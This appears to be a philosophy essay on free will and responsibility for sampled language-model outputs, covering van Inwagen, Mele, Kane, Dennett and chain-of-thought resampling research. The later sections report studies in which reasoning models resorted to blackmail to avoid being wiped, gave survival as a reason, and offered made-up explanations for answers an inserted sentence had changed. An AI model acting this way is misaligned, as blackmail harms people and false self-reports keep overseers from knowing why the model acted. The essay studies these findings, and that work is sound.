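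List could answer that the owner of a scratch card isn't choosing whether to win. He distinguishes between openness that comes from randomness and openness that consists in an agent having several options. Only the second matters for free will, and we find it in the sciences that explain behaviour by what agents could choose. This reply deals with the scratch card, but it also makes the split between 64 and 36 seeds the wrong kind of openness. The toy model can at most show that determinism at one level doesn't rule out options at another, not that the assistant has any options.

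Agents of firm character pose a more serious difficulty. In List's toy model, a coarser state can lead to an outcome only if at least one of its detailed states does. Suppose a user asks the assistant to help poison a neighbour, and it declines with every random seed. No branch leads to its helping, so by this standard it has only one option. Yet List says that he predictably orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants and could order something else. For that to be true in the toy model, some state of his brain that realises the same tastes and beliefs would have to lead to his ordering wine. Such a state may exist, but it would be odd if his freedom in restaurants depended on it. If it doesn't, his options come from something other than the branching.

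### Do alternatives need chance?

We can isolate the role of chance by changing only the source of the random numbers. List mentions photons that hit a half-transparent mirror, each with a 50% chance of passing through. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determines which ones do. Suppose such a device replaces the assistant's pseudo-random generator. The assistant's scores and probabilities stay the same, and no user could notice the difference. It is hard to believe that the assistant can now do anything it couldn't do before, yet someone who accepts the Consequence Argument should say that the change removes an obstacle to alternatives.

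The opposite change is to fix the seed permanently at 57 in the settings. The assistant then gives the same reply to the same request every time. On the support view, if the deployed system includes its seed, fixing the seed removes one of the assistant's two options, just as truncation could. But the reply still depends on how the assistant weighs the request. With the noise fixed at 0.2 and 1.1, it complies whenever the score of "comply" exceeds that of "decline" by more than 0.9. The original gap of 0.7 was too small, but the manager's extra information would have raised it to 1.2, which is enough. At temperature zero, any gap above zero would be enough.

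Fresh noise only moves this threshold up or down. By Schwarz's test, an agent has an alternative if some variation in its beliefs and desires would lead it to another decision. The assistant can therefore comply even with the seed fixed at 57, provided that its scores work enough like beliefs and desires. By the same test, the man who never orders wine can order it, since he would if he wanted to. This dependence on beliefs and desires is just as real in a deterministic system, so on this account having alternatives doesn't require chance.

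List thinks that accounts of this type water down the idea of free will by reducing "could have done otherwise" to what would have happened if things had been slightly different. Defenders of the Consequence Argument would add that the manager's request and the assistant's leanings were already settled, so a different reply would have required a different past. They think an alternative requires real chance, which a pseudo-random generator can't supply. But even for them chance isn't enough, because if a photon made the assistant comply, it would still be unclear whether the assistant had any control over its reply.

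## The same request sent a thousand times

Suppose the manager's request for a glowing reference goes to the assistant 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. With the probabilities from the original case, we should expect about 600 glowing letters, 300 refusals, 90 candid letters and 10 pieces of nonsense. The counts will vary from batch to batch. For refusals, the standard deviation is √(1000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so 19 batches out of 20 should contain between about 272 and 328 refusals.

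Run 17 might produce a refusal and run 18 a glowing letter, even though the request, the trained weights and the probabilities are the same in both. Only the random numbers differ, and they have nothing to do with the worker, the manager or honesty. Anyone who wants to thank the assistant for refusing in run 17 has to explain what it contributed to that run but not to run 18.

### Rewinding Alice

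Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument concerns determinism, but he has also argued that indeterminism causes trouble for free will. In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), he imagined Alice deciding whether to lie when the past and the laws of nature leave her decision open. God then returns the universe to the moment before she decides and lets events run again, a thousand times. In the passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*, Alice tells the truth in 493 of 1,001 runs and lies in 508. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. He concludes that the original decision must have been a matter of chance too, because it was just like the replays.

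Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If Alice's decision is undetermined, the share of lies would almost certainly settle down to some definite number as the replays continued.
2. If it would, then just before she decided, her lying had a definite objective probability.
3. An act with a definite objective probability at a certain time can't be a free act at that time.
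4. So if Alice's decision is undetermined, it isn't free.

Most critics attack step 3, but Buchak attacks step 1. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which implies that the share of heads in a long series of tosses will probably be close to the coin's probability of landing heads. The law applies only to things that have a fixed probability. Perhaps Alice would lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would then be 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100, 9% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000, and would never settle. We can call this unlikely only if we already assume that Alice has a fixed probability of lying, which the argument was supposed to prove.

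This reply doesn't work for the assistant, because its sampler draws from probabilities the network has computed. The first two steps are therefore true by design, and only step 3 is open to dispute. We can also run the experiment on the assistant, which we can't do with Alice because we can't rewind her.

In another respect, the machine is a poor example for van Inwagen's purposes, because he supposes that nothing before the decision settles it. If the sampler starts from a seed, the decision is already settled, and a true rewind of run 17 would restore the seed and produce the same refusal every time. Sending the request again is more like giving 1,000 copies of Alice the same decision, each with a small hidden difference. The runs would be replays in his sense only if the sampler had a source of real chance.

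Van Inwagen is sure that people have free will, which is why he calls it a mystery rather than an illusion. Anyone who shares his confidence has reason to suspect that one of the steps in the argument is wrong, even if they can't tell which. Few people are as confident that the assistant decides freely, so most of us have less reason to resist the conclusion in its case.

Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, replies that no pattern of results across the replays would count in favour of control. If Alice lied every time, she would seem to have had no alternative. If the share of lies never settled, she would seem merely erratic. The results of the replays are therefore poor evidence that she lacks control.

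We can learn more from the assistant by changing the request than by replaying it, because replays keep all the reasons the same and so can't show whether reasons make any difference. Suppose we add that the careless worker has applied to drive a school bus, and refusals rise from 300 to 850. Each reply would still depend on a draw, but the increase would show that something in the assistant responds to the danger to the children. This would be evidence of control over how often it refuses, whatever we conclude about any single refusal.

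### Two runs are enough

The philosopher Alfred Mele raised a similar difficulty, known as the problem of present luck, that doesn't depend on long series or settled ratios. Kearns and Mele quote a short statement of it by John Fischer, who describes it as a challenge from differences in decisions between possible worlds without any differences in the conditions beforehand. For someone called Joe, who makes an undetermined decision at noon, the objection goes like this:

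1. There is a possible world with the same laws of nature, and the same past up to noon, in which Joe decides the other way.
2. Joe's reasons, character and efforts before noon are the same in both worlds.
3. So nothing about Joe accounts for the difference between his two decisions, and the difference is just luck.
4. If it is just luck, it is hard to see how it was up to Joe which decision he made.

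Buchak's reply to van Inwagen doesn't help here, because none of these steps involves a probability. Even if Joe's decision had no definite probability, the two worlds would still differ, and nothing about Joe would explain the difference.

Runs 17 and 18 look like an actual pair of this kind, but they differ before the reply because the random numbers differ, and those numbers completely explain why one run ended in a refusal. Joe's two decisions have no such explanation. This probably puts the assistant in a worse position than Joe. Since nothing else settled Joe's decision, a defender of free will can still maintain that Joe settled it, however mysterious that may be. A random number settled the assistant's decision, and the assistant's weighing of the request had no influence on that number.

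Mele doesn't treat the problem as a refutation of free will. In *Libertarianism, Compatibilism, and Luck* (2015), he recalls that he offered a solution when he developed the problem. The paper also discusses whether a similar problem arises for compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if determinism is true. The assistant may be a case where it does. Compatibilists may think that weighing reasons properly is enough for a free choice, but they still have to explain what a random draw after the weighing does to that choice.

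Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, describes a human case much closer to the machine. Clara can accept a bet by turning a key on a device that lights either a red or a white lamp, with equal probability, depending on a quantum event. It may be up to Clara whether a lamp lights, but not which one. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a smaller device in her head. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain just before she decides, making her equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. It works only half the time, but by coincidence the two decisions are also equally probable when it doesn't work.

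Shabo first argues that when the small device is active, Clara's turning the key is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp. He then argues that it is no more up to her when the device is inactive. In replays we would see differences, such as whether she acted on her own reasons, but none that would give her power over which decision occurred. She had reasons for both decisions, and we would still have to explain why it was up to her which reasons she acted on.

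That second step is the disputed one for people. An argument about the assistant can leave it out, because the assistant uses a randomising device in every reply. However, Clara's device gives her options even probabilities in place of those her own deliberation would have produced, while the sampler uses the probabilities the network produces. If the network gives refusals a probability of 0.99, about 99 replies in 100 will be refusals. Shabo deliberately sets aside this kind of influence over the probabilities and asks only whether the outcome is up to Clara once they are in place. That is a fair way to define the question, but influence over the probabilities could still be a kind of control worth having.

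### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends a much broader conclusion, that language models are not the sort of thing that can be morally responsible. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed to a course of action and can be asked to answer for it, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not.
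2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will consists in, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

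Intentionality here means being about something. If you see a dog and think "there is a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog, and it means something to you. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the first kind of intentionality intrinsic and the second derived. Self-attributed action means taking what you do as your own and being able to answer for it.

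For the fourth premise, Keshet relies mostly on how language models learn. They pick up statistical patterns among words, and Keshet follows the philosopher John Searle in holding that handling symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding them. Keshet adds that when sampling produces different replies to the same prompt, the model isn't choosing among alternatives, though it might look that way, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

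The remark that a random draw never turns an output into someone's act seems right, and the cases of Alice, Joe and Clara all support it. But it doesn't help to show that language models have no intentions. If we set the temperature to zero, the sampling disappears, but Keshet's other reasons for the fourth premise remain just as strong. The remark can also be true of agents that plainly have intentions, such as Clara, even though the device in her head doesn't make her decisions any more her own. So one can accept the remark and still think that some systems that use random draws have intentions.

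Randomness doesn't necessarily take authorship away. A novelist who can't decide between two titles and flips a coin is still the author of the book.

Keshet also states that sampling happens only when people use the model, not during training. That is true of the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text that people wrote, but reinforcement learning rewards answers sampled from the model itself. The training that taught a small Qwen model to pick outcomes more evenly worked this way. If training rewards a refusal that first came up by chance, the model can start to refuse regularly.

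Functionalists would reject the fourth premise, or at least Keshet's grounds for it. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or a computer. Suppose some state of the assistant makes it avoid false statements in many conversations, and here combines with what the manager said about the worker to make a refusal more likely. A functionalist could call that state a preference for honesty. Keshet replies that a system may match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to the system. But functionalists usually care about the causes inside a system as well as its behaviour, and there is some evidence about those causes. Lindsey's experiments with inserted words revealed only an unreliable ability, but they are hard to reconcile with Keshet's statement that nothing in a model's computation involves self-reference.

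Compatibilists can accept the third premise, since Keshet explicitly doesn't require free will to be undetermined, but does require an agent to respond to reasons and own its actions. They would dispute the claim that models don't respond to reasons. If the assistant refuses far more often when it learns about the school bus, it responds to a reason, at least in its behaviour. Keshet would say that statistical correlations govern this behaviour and that the assistant doesn't recognise the reason as a reason. A compatibilist can answer that a full description of someone's neurons wouldn't include reasons either, and that such a description is compatible with one that does. Keshet can still object that the assistant must recognise reasons as reasons, and we can't determine whether it does by counting refusals.

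The 1,000 runs give Keshet some support on commitment. Someone committed to honest references wouldn't write 600 dishonest ones. But an assistant that refuses every time to help poison a neighbour behaves as if it had a commitment about poisoning. If constancy is a sign of commitment, a model could have commitments on some subjects and none on others, whereas Keshet's argument covers all language models. Keshet can reply that constancy isn't enough for commitment, because a good thermometer is constant too.

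### Trying for an undetermined result

The philosopher Robert Kane thinks that an agent can be responsible for an undetermined result. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) describes a husband who swings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table top during an argument, intending to break it. Some indeterminism in his nerves leaves open until impact whether he will hit it hard enough. If the glass breaks, telling his wife "Chance did it, not me" would be a poor excuse. Similarly, an assassin whose arm might waver is responsible for the killing if he hits the prime minister, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do.

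The assassin wants only one result, so a miss is merely chance. For free will, Kane needs cases in which either result would be the agent's own. His main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help out of conscience, and to go on out of ambition. Kane suggests that two connected networks of neurons represent these motives, and that the activity of each creates noise that the other has to overcome. Whichever motive wins, she does something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses at that moment.

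The assistant might resemble her in having reasons on both sides, if its leanings towards honesty and towards helping the manager count as motives. But its random numbers don't come from a conflict between them, since the generator works the same way when a user asks for the capital of France. This difference may be less important than it seems, because the random numbers matter only when more than one reply has a substantial probability. If the network gives one reply a probability of 0.999, the draw hardly ever changes which reply is sent. The assassin who hits his target is also no less responsible if his tremor has nothing to do with his motives.

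It is harder to find anything in the assistant like the woman's two efforts. The network computes scores for possible next words, and a high score for the first word of a refusal isn't obviously an attempt to refuse. We would need evidence that before the draw the assistant is already trying to do each of the two things, and the numbers 0.60 and 0.30 don't provide it.

Kane's critics question the double effort even in people. Campbell sorts their objections into three groups. Some critics demand an explanation of why the agent made one choice and not the other, which is Mele's problem again. Others think that trying to do two incompatible things at once makes no sense, or that it would make the agent responsible for too much, because people are responsible for what they try to do as well as for what they do. A third group objects to where Kane puts the indeterminism in the process. On Kane's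 model, the assistant was trying to write a dishonest letter even in the 300 runs in which it refused, so if the worry about too much responsibility is sound, it would deserve some blame for trying in every run.

Kane also requires what he calls ultimate responsibility. When an act flows from someone's character, the person must be partly responsible for that character, because of earlier undetermined choices that helped form it. The assistant's leanings come from its training. A refusal that came up by chance in training and earned a reward did help form the later assistant, which looks a little like one of Kane's self-forming choices. But the developers decided what to reward, so the resulting character is mainly their work. The assistant could at most have a lesser freedom that Kane also recognises, the freedom to act voluntarily and for reasons, without coercion or control by others.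 Even that is doubtful, because an operator writes the assistant's instructions.

### Picking, choosing and drawing

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing, which helps to explain why some random draws seem harmless and others don't. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* reports that they use "choosing" for cases where differences in a person's preferences determine which alternative the person takes. If someone offers you a bowl of identical sweets and you want one, you have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one, so you pick. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* adds that picking need not be trivial, since it requires only that the reasons be equally balanced. A skydiver who takes one of two identical parachutes picks it, although a great deal depends on having one.

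*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) describes four ways to decide when reasons fail to single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. Someone who just reaches for a sweet is picking, but if they roll a die to decide which sweet to take, they are randomising, because a device determines the choice.

The assistant's draw doesn't fit easily under either heading. If the sampler is part of the assistant, the draw is a bit like picking, since a process inside the assistant settles the choice. If the assistant is only the network, a device settles the choice, but the operator decided to use that device, whereas the patrol agent would make that decision itself by calling a random-number tool. The sampler also works the same way whether or not there is a reason to prefer one option, as a comparison of several draws shows.

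| Draw | Probability | Reasons | Similar human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the worker "diligent" or "conscientious" | 0.5 each | Equal | Taking one of two identical sweets |
| Writing the glowing letter or refusing | 0.60 and 0.30 | Serious ones on both sides | Flipping a coin over whether to help a victim |
| Putting another worker's name in the letter | One in a million | All against it | The assassin's arm wavering |

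Nothing is lost when the synonym is picked at random. If the assistant can be the author of a letter at all, it can be the author of this one without having chosen "diligent" over "conscientious", just as someone can choose to eat a sweet without choosing that sweet over the one next to it.

The draw between the letter and the refusal differs from the cases in *Picking and Choosing*, where the reasons balance exactly, because here the reasons are of different kinds. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* describes hard cases in which there are reasons for each option, but comparing them doesn't settle which option to take. Picking arbitrarily seems wrong in such cases, and the paper explains this by suggesting that we may have a reason to choose rather than pick, which can come from the choice itself and not from any of the options. That is plausible for the reference, since one ought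 to make up one's mind about whether to mislead an employer.

If the reasons for complying were twice as strong as the reasons for refusing, that would be a reason to comply every time. So the fact that the assistant complies twice as often as it refuses doesn't make it any more reasonable to choose by random draw.

Randomising in hard cases can also lose you money. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that it is harmless between options that a person considers equally good, but that doing it systematically between options a person can't compare may lead to a series of decisions that loses money. For example, suppose you can't compare a holiday in Rome with a new bicycle, and still couldn't if either were 50 euros cheaper. You have the holiday, which comes with 50 euros of spending money. Someone offers you the bicycle for it, and you toss a coin and swap. Then someone offers you the same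 holiday without the spending money in exchange for the bicycle, and you toss a coin and swap again. You have lost 50 euros, though you didn't think either swap was for the worse. The paper's remedy is to select one of the options deliberately.

The assistant has a similar weakness, because a manager who gets a refusal can send the request again. The probability of at least one glowing letter in n attempts is

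1 − 0.4^n

which is 0.60 for one attempt, 0.84 for two, 0.94 for three and 0.99 for five. The refusals therefore protect the next employer only from managers who give up quickly. Resending the request to get "conscientious" in place of "diligent" would do no harm to anyone.

Nothing favoured the wrong name, and if the assistant was trying to do anything, it was trying to write the right one, so the wrong name is neither a pick nor a choice. Shabo reports that Laura Ekstrom distinguishes two meanings of "chance". An event may be a matter of chance because its probability was below 1, or because it happened unpredictably and without any intention or purpose. The wrong name is a matter of chance in both senses, while the glowing letter is a matter of chance in the first sense but perhaps not in the second.

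The probability of seeing this error at least once is only about one in a thousand across 1,000 letters, but about 63% across a million. Truncation would remove the error, so an operator who samples without truncation at that scale has accepted it in advance, even though nobody can predict which letter will contain it.

### Credit for the probabilities alone

Perhaps the assistant's 0.30 probability of refusing reflects what the assistant is like, while the refusal in run 17 does not. On this intermediate position, runs 17 and 18 deserve the same moral assessment because the assistant had the same leanings in both. We can then accept van Inwagen's and Mele's point about particular results and still say that one assistant is more honest than another.

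It also leaves a use for praise. Suppose we don't know whether an assistant refuses such requests 30% or 90% of the time, and we think the two equally likely. After one refusal, the probability that it is the more honest kind rises to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75

A single refusal is a good reason to think better of an assistant, even if all the credit belongs to the probabilities its actions are sampled from. We rarely see a person face the same decision twice, which may be partly why we judge people by single acts. But once we have counted an assistant's refusals across 1,000 runs of the same request, the refusal in run 17 adds almost no information.

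However, the probabilities depend partly on the temperature the operator sets. If the four kinds of reply were four single words, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of the glowing letter from 0.60 to 0.45. The combined probability of the two honest replies, refusing and writing a candid letter, would rise from 0.39 to 0.49. It would be strange to say that this made the assistant more honest, especially as the probability of nonsense would also rise, from 0.01 to about 0.06. The network's scores, and how they change when the reasons change, are a better guide to what the assistant is like.

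Kane's assassin shows that the intermediate position can't be right about every random result. If he has a 0.6 probability of hitting the prime minister and hits, we blame him for a killing, not just for a 0.6 probability of one. He had already settled on his aim, and chance affected only whether he achieved it. In the reference case, chance affects which aim the assistant pursues, if any, and this seems to be the difference that matters. An assistant that tries to add up a column of figures and gets it right 95 times in 100 can take credit for its correct answers. But if an assistant refuses in run 17 because of a random number, it can take credit only for having been fairly likely to refuse.

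Each of the 600 glowing letters is dishonest and could mislead an employer. On the intermediate position, the assistant is answerable for none of them in particular, but other people are answerable for them. The manager asked for the letter, wanted it and got it, so by Kane's standard the manager is responsible for it in much the same way as the assassin is for the killing, even though the assistant might not have complied. Keshet places responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and chance is a poor excuse for most of them. A company that can't predict a single reply can still expect 600,000 glowing letters from a million such requests, give or take about 1,000.

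If blaming the assistant has any point, it is to change what the assistant does later. Reinforcement learning already does this when it rewards a sampled refusal and penalises a sampled reply that complies, even though the model was in the same state before producing each. This would be unfair if it were meant to judge what each run deserved, but it is a sensible way to make refusals more common.

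Welfare depends much less on who or what was responsible for a result. A lottery winner is better off even though they did nothing to make their number win. Suppose the model that can end an abusive conversation does so with a probability of 0.2 after each insult. In 1,000 such conversations, it will leave about 200 times after the first insult, and about 107 conversations will still be going on after the tenth. If insults are bad for the model, those 107 conversations are much worse for it than the first 200, although its inclination to leave was the same in all of them. The long conversations therefore don't show that the model minded the insults less or had agreed to put up with them.

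The intermediate position does affect one part of welfare, the value that Sen thought choosing could add. If the draw settles when the model leaves, a model that leaves after the first insult benefits from being gone, but it may not also benefit from having chosen that moment. To provide this second benefit, a company would have to make leaving depend more on the model's preferences and less on the draw. For example, it could ask the model several times whether it wants to stay and end the conversation if the model consistently says no.

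## A model that samples its reasoning before it answers

So far the assistant has replied to the manager's request without writing anything first. Many recent models are reasoning models, which write a long working text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They sample this text word by word, like any other, so a sentence that comes up by chance near the start can change the probability of every later sentence and of the answer.

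Suppose a reasoning model can only refuse the manager's request or write the glowing letter. With a probability of 0.4, its first sentence is about honesty and points out that the next employer will rely on the letter. With a probability of 0.6, it is about loyalty and points out that the model is supposed to help the manager. The model then refuses with a probability of 0.9 after the honesty sentence and 0.1 after the loyalty sentence, so its overall probability of refusing is

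0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

The answer is very uncertain before the model samples its first sentence of reasoning, and either sentence nearly settles it. By the entropy measure used earlier, the model has about 1.97 effective alternatives at the start and about 1.38 after either sentence. Someone who counted only the replies couldn't tell this model from one that draws its reply in a single step with a 0.42 probability of refusing. In the single-step model, chance determines the reply after the reasons have been weighed, whereas here it mostly determines which reason the model considers.

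### Regenerating the text from a chosen point

Researchers can find where an answer becomes settled by cutting off a chain of thought after a given sentence, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting the answers. In the example, about 42 in 100 continuations would end in refusal from the start, 90 after the honesty sentence, and 10 after the loyalty sentence.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They picked ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

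Their measure of a sentence's influence compares the answers that follow it with the answers that follow a different sentence in the same place. They let the model rewrite the sentence and carry on, and they discard rewrites that mean much the same as the original. If p(a) is the probability of answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is its probability after the original, the influence is

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

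For the honesty sentence, the different sentence is the one about loyalty, so D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If the researchers had kept the rewrites that were also about honesty, they would have compared 0.42 with 0.9, and D would have been only 0.70.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences, but earlier plans had often made them inevitable. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, needs only three binary digits. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. The thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal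 first, and the chance of success rose sharply. When researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, they missed this turning point, because the model hadn't yet done the planned calculation.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticise D because it measures how much a sentence changes the answers but not in which direction. They prefer a sentence's "advantage", which is the probability of a given outcome after the sentence minus the probability before it.

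| First sentence | Probability of refusing afterwards | D | Advantage for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 1.76 | +0.48 |
| Loyalty | 0.1 | 1.76 | −0.32 |

In their own tests, few sentences mattered much. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 0.1, and only about 2% of the steps written by a small Qwen model did. With the model's longer "thinking" mode on, the share was even lower, and in 61% of responses a correct answer was more likely than not at every step. *Thought Anchors* used only problems on which the model was unsure, so it probably makes reasoning look more open than it usually is, as does the two-sentence example. On easy questions, the question itself may nearly settle the answer before the reasoning starts.

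The text was also a poor guide to which steps mattered. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also asked language models without special training to pick out the consequential steps. The best one scored a ninth of the limit set by noise in the data.

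Regeneration is a fair test of what could have come next, because the actual continuation was itself one draw from the same probabilities. It shows roughly how likely each answer was at each point, and when one became nearly certain. A sample of 100 continuations has a 37% chance of missing an answer that has a probability of 1%, and its estimates can be off by about ten percentage points when two answers are equally likely.

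More continuations would fix this, but they wouldn't show whether an answer was up to the model. A model that guesses the code of a safe would also produce many different codes if we regenerated its text. A low score also doesn't show that a step was unnecessary. If a model would always work out an intermediate result, the step that states the result has an advantage of zero, even though the answer depends on it.

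### Did the stated reasons matter?

A chain of thought often includes reasons, and regenerating it can help test whether they made any difference. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at five o'clock. Some models respond with blackmail. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

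If a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model may make the same point again later. Researchers therefore resampled whenever a similar sentence reappeared, until the idea no longer came up, and counted how many rounds this took. They then compared the original outcomes with those of continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove, typically taking one to four rounds, but removing them hardly changed what the models did. Their influence, measured by D, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

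Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations and did not cause the decision. Their evidence for this is good, but it is weaker evidence against a survival motive. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt after the researchers removed every statement about survival, and a model could respond to the threat without mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't rule out such a motive inside the network.

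Their second experiment shows how a cause can affect a model's answer without appearing in the text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall. Models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had a hint. In cases like this, unlike the example with honesty and loyalty, there is no single sentence at which the model chose.

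### Inserted sentences and sampled ones

The researchers also tried to prevent blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested another approach. They wrote some themselves and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. These sentences had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point reduced blackmail much more, and some eliminated it.

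The immediate effects were less clear-cut. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the foreign sentences and 11% of its own. It changed its plan slightly less often after foreign sentences (62% to 65%) than after its own (67%). In mathematics, however, it ignored 32% of its own sentences and only 9% of the handwritten ones.

A language model computes its next probabilities from the text, which contains no record of whether a sampler drew a sentence or a researcher typed it. If the words are the same, the probabilities of everything that follows are the same too. So the sampled sentences in these results must have worked better because of their wording and how well they fitted what came before, not because the model drew them itself. Likewise, once the honesty sentence is on the page, the random number that put it there makes no difference to the rest of the reasoning.

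Inserted text can also have a large effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without an inserted sentence, the models included the most expected item, such as Einstein, over 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating a decision to leave that item out, the models included it in only 7% to 44% of their answers, depending on the model and the reason given. The effect may have been this large because the inserted sentence stated a decision, whereas the sentences in the blackmail study mostly raised a doubt that the model could set aside.

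When Hao and colleagues asked why Einstein was missing, the models' answers rarely included the inserted reason. When that reason was a hatred of humans, it appeared in 1% to 18% of answers, and the rest gave a made-up reason that sounded more respectable. Asking a model afterwards is therefore not a reliable way to find out which thought changed its decision.

### Chance before judgement

Philosophers had already considered placing chance earlier in a decision instead of at the end. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett proposed that when someone faces an important decision, something in them generates considerations, partly at random. The person then rejects some, weighs the others and decides.

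In his example, Jones has a week to choose between a job at the University of Chicago and one at Swarthmore College. Six considerations occur to her, and because of them she accepts the Swarthmore job. After she has telephoned the college, a seventh occurs to her, and she realises that it would have made her choose Chicago. If chance affects which considerations occur to her, nobody could have predicted her decision, even with full knowledge of her beliefs and desires. But whichever job she took, she would have taken it for good reasons that she had weighed.

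Dennett thought this was the only sensible place for chance. He called it "insane" to hope for a coin flip between working out the best thing to do and doing it. He also compared deciding to inventing, where a mind selects what is valuable from a partly random supply of ideas. Selecting in this way gives a person a better claim to be the author of a decision than if the weight of the reasons simply settled it.

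Education still matters in his model because it can change which considerations are likely to occur to someone. Prejudice can presumably do the same. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. When it wrote that the question was only whether to interview, its probability of saying yes rose by up to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the résumé. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to be slightly more common when the name on the same résumé suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. *Thought Branches* estimates that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for about three quarters of the name's effect on the decision.

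The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a similar proposal by Mele. It may be undetermined which beliefs come to mind while a person deliberates, but their judgement of what is best can then determine their decision. Mele limits the indeterminism to beliefs that the person couldn't control the arrival of even in a deterministic world, so they lose little or no control. They also gain what he calls ultimate control, which means that outside causes alone never guarantee the decision before it is made.

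The two proposals differ over pseudo-random numbers. Dennett concluded that a deterministic generator would do just as well as a truly random one, as long as its output had no pattern. A reasoning model that samples with an ordinary seed can therefore fit his account, but it would lack Mele's ultimate control if the seed counts as external.

Neither proposal removes the objection from luck, which can be raised about the earlier stage instead. Jones didn't choose which considerations would occur to her. If they determined her decision, a rule like Beta, from the Consequence Argument, implies that she had no choice about the decision either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mele apparently has to reject such a rule.

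### When the judging is sampled too

In the example with honesty and loyalty, chance enters twice. The model draws a consideration and then draws its answer, and the answer goes against the consideration in

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10

of all runs. In one run in ten, then, the model raises honesty and writes the glowing letter, or raises loyalty and refuses. If nothing in the rest of its reasoning explains this, it looks like the coin flip that Dennett called insane.

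An operator could prevent it by sampling the reasoning as usual and setting the temperature to zero for the answer. The model would then always refuse after the honesty sentence and never after the loyalty sentence. Its overall probability of refusing would fall slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40, but chance would affect only which consideration came up.

Even so, Dennett's model would fit imperfectly. He describes an agent that generates considerations and then judges them, whereas a reasoning model uses the same network and sampler for both. "Is that really fair to the next employer?" is a judgement on what came before, but it is also sampled, so it may not come up. In *Thought Anchors*, sentences like this, which express doubt or change the plan, were among the most influential. Dennett also thought that our sense of freedom owes a lot to smaller decisions, such as when to stop deliberating.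 A reasoning model makes that decision by sampling a marker that ends its reasoning.

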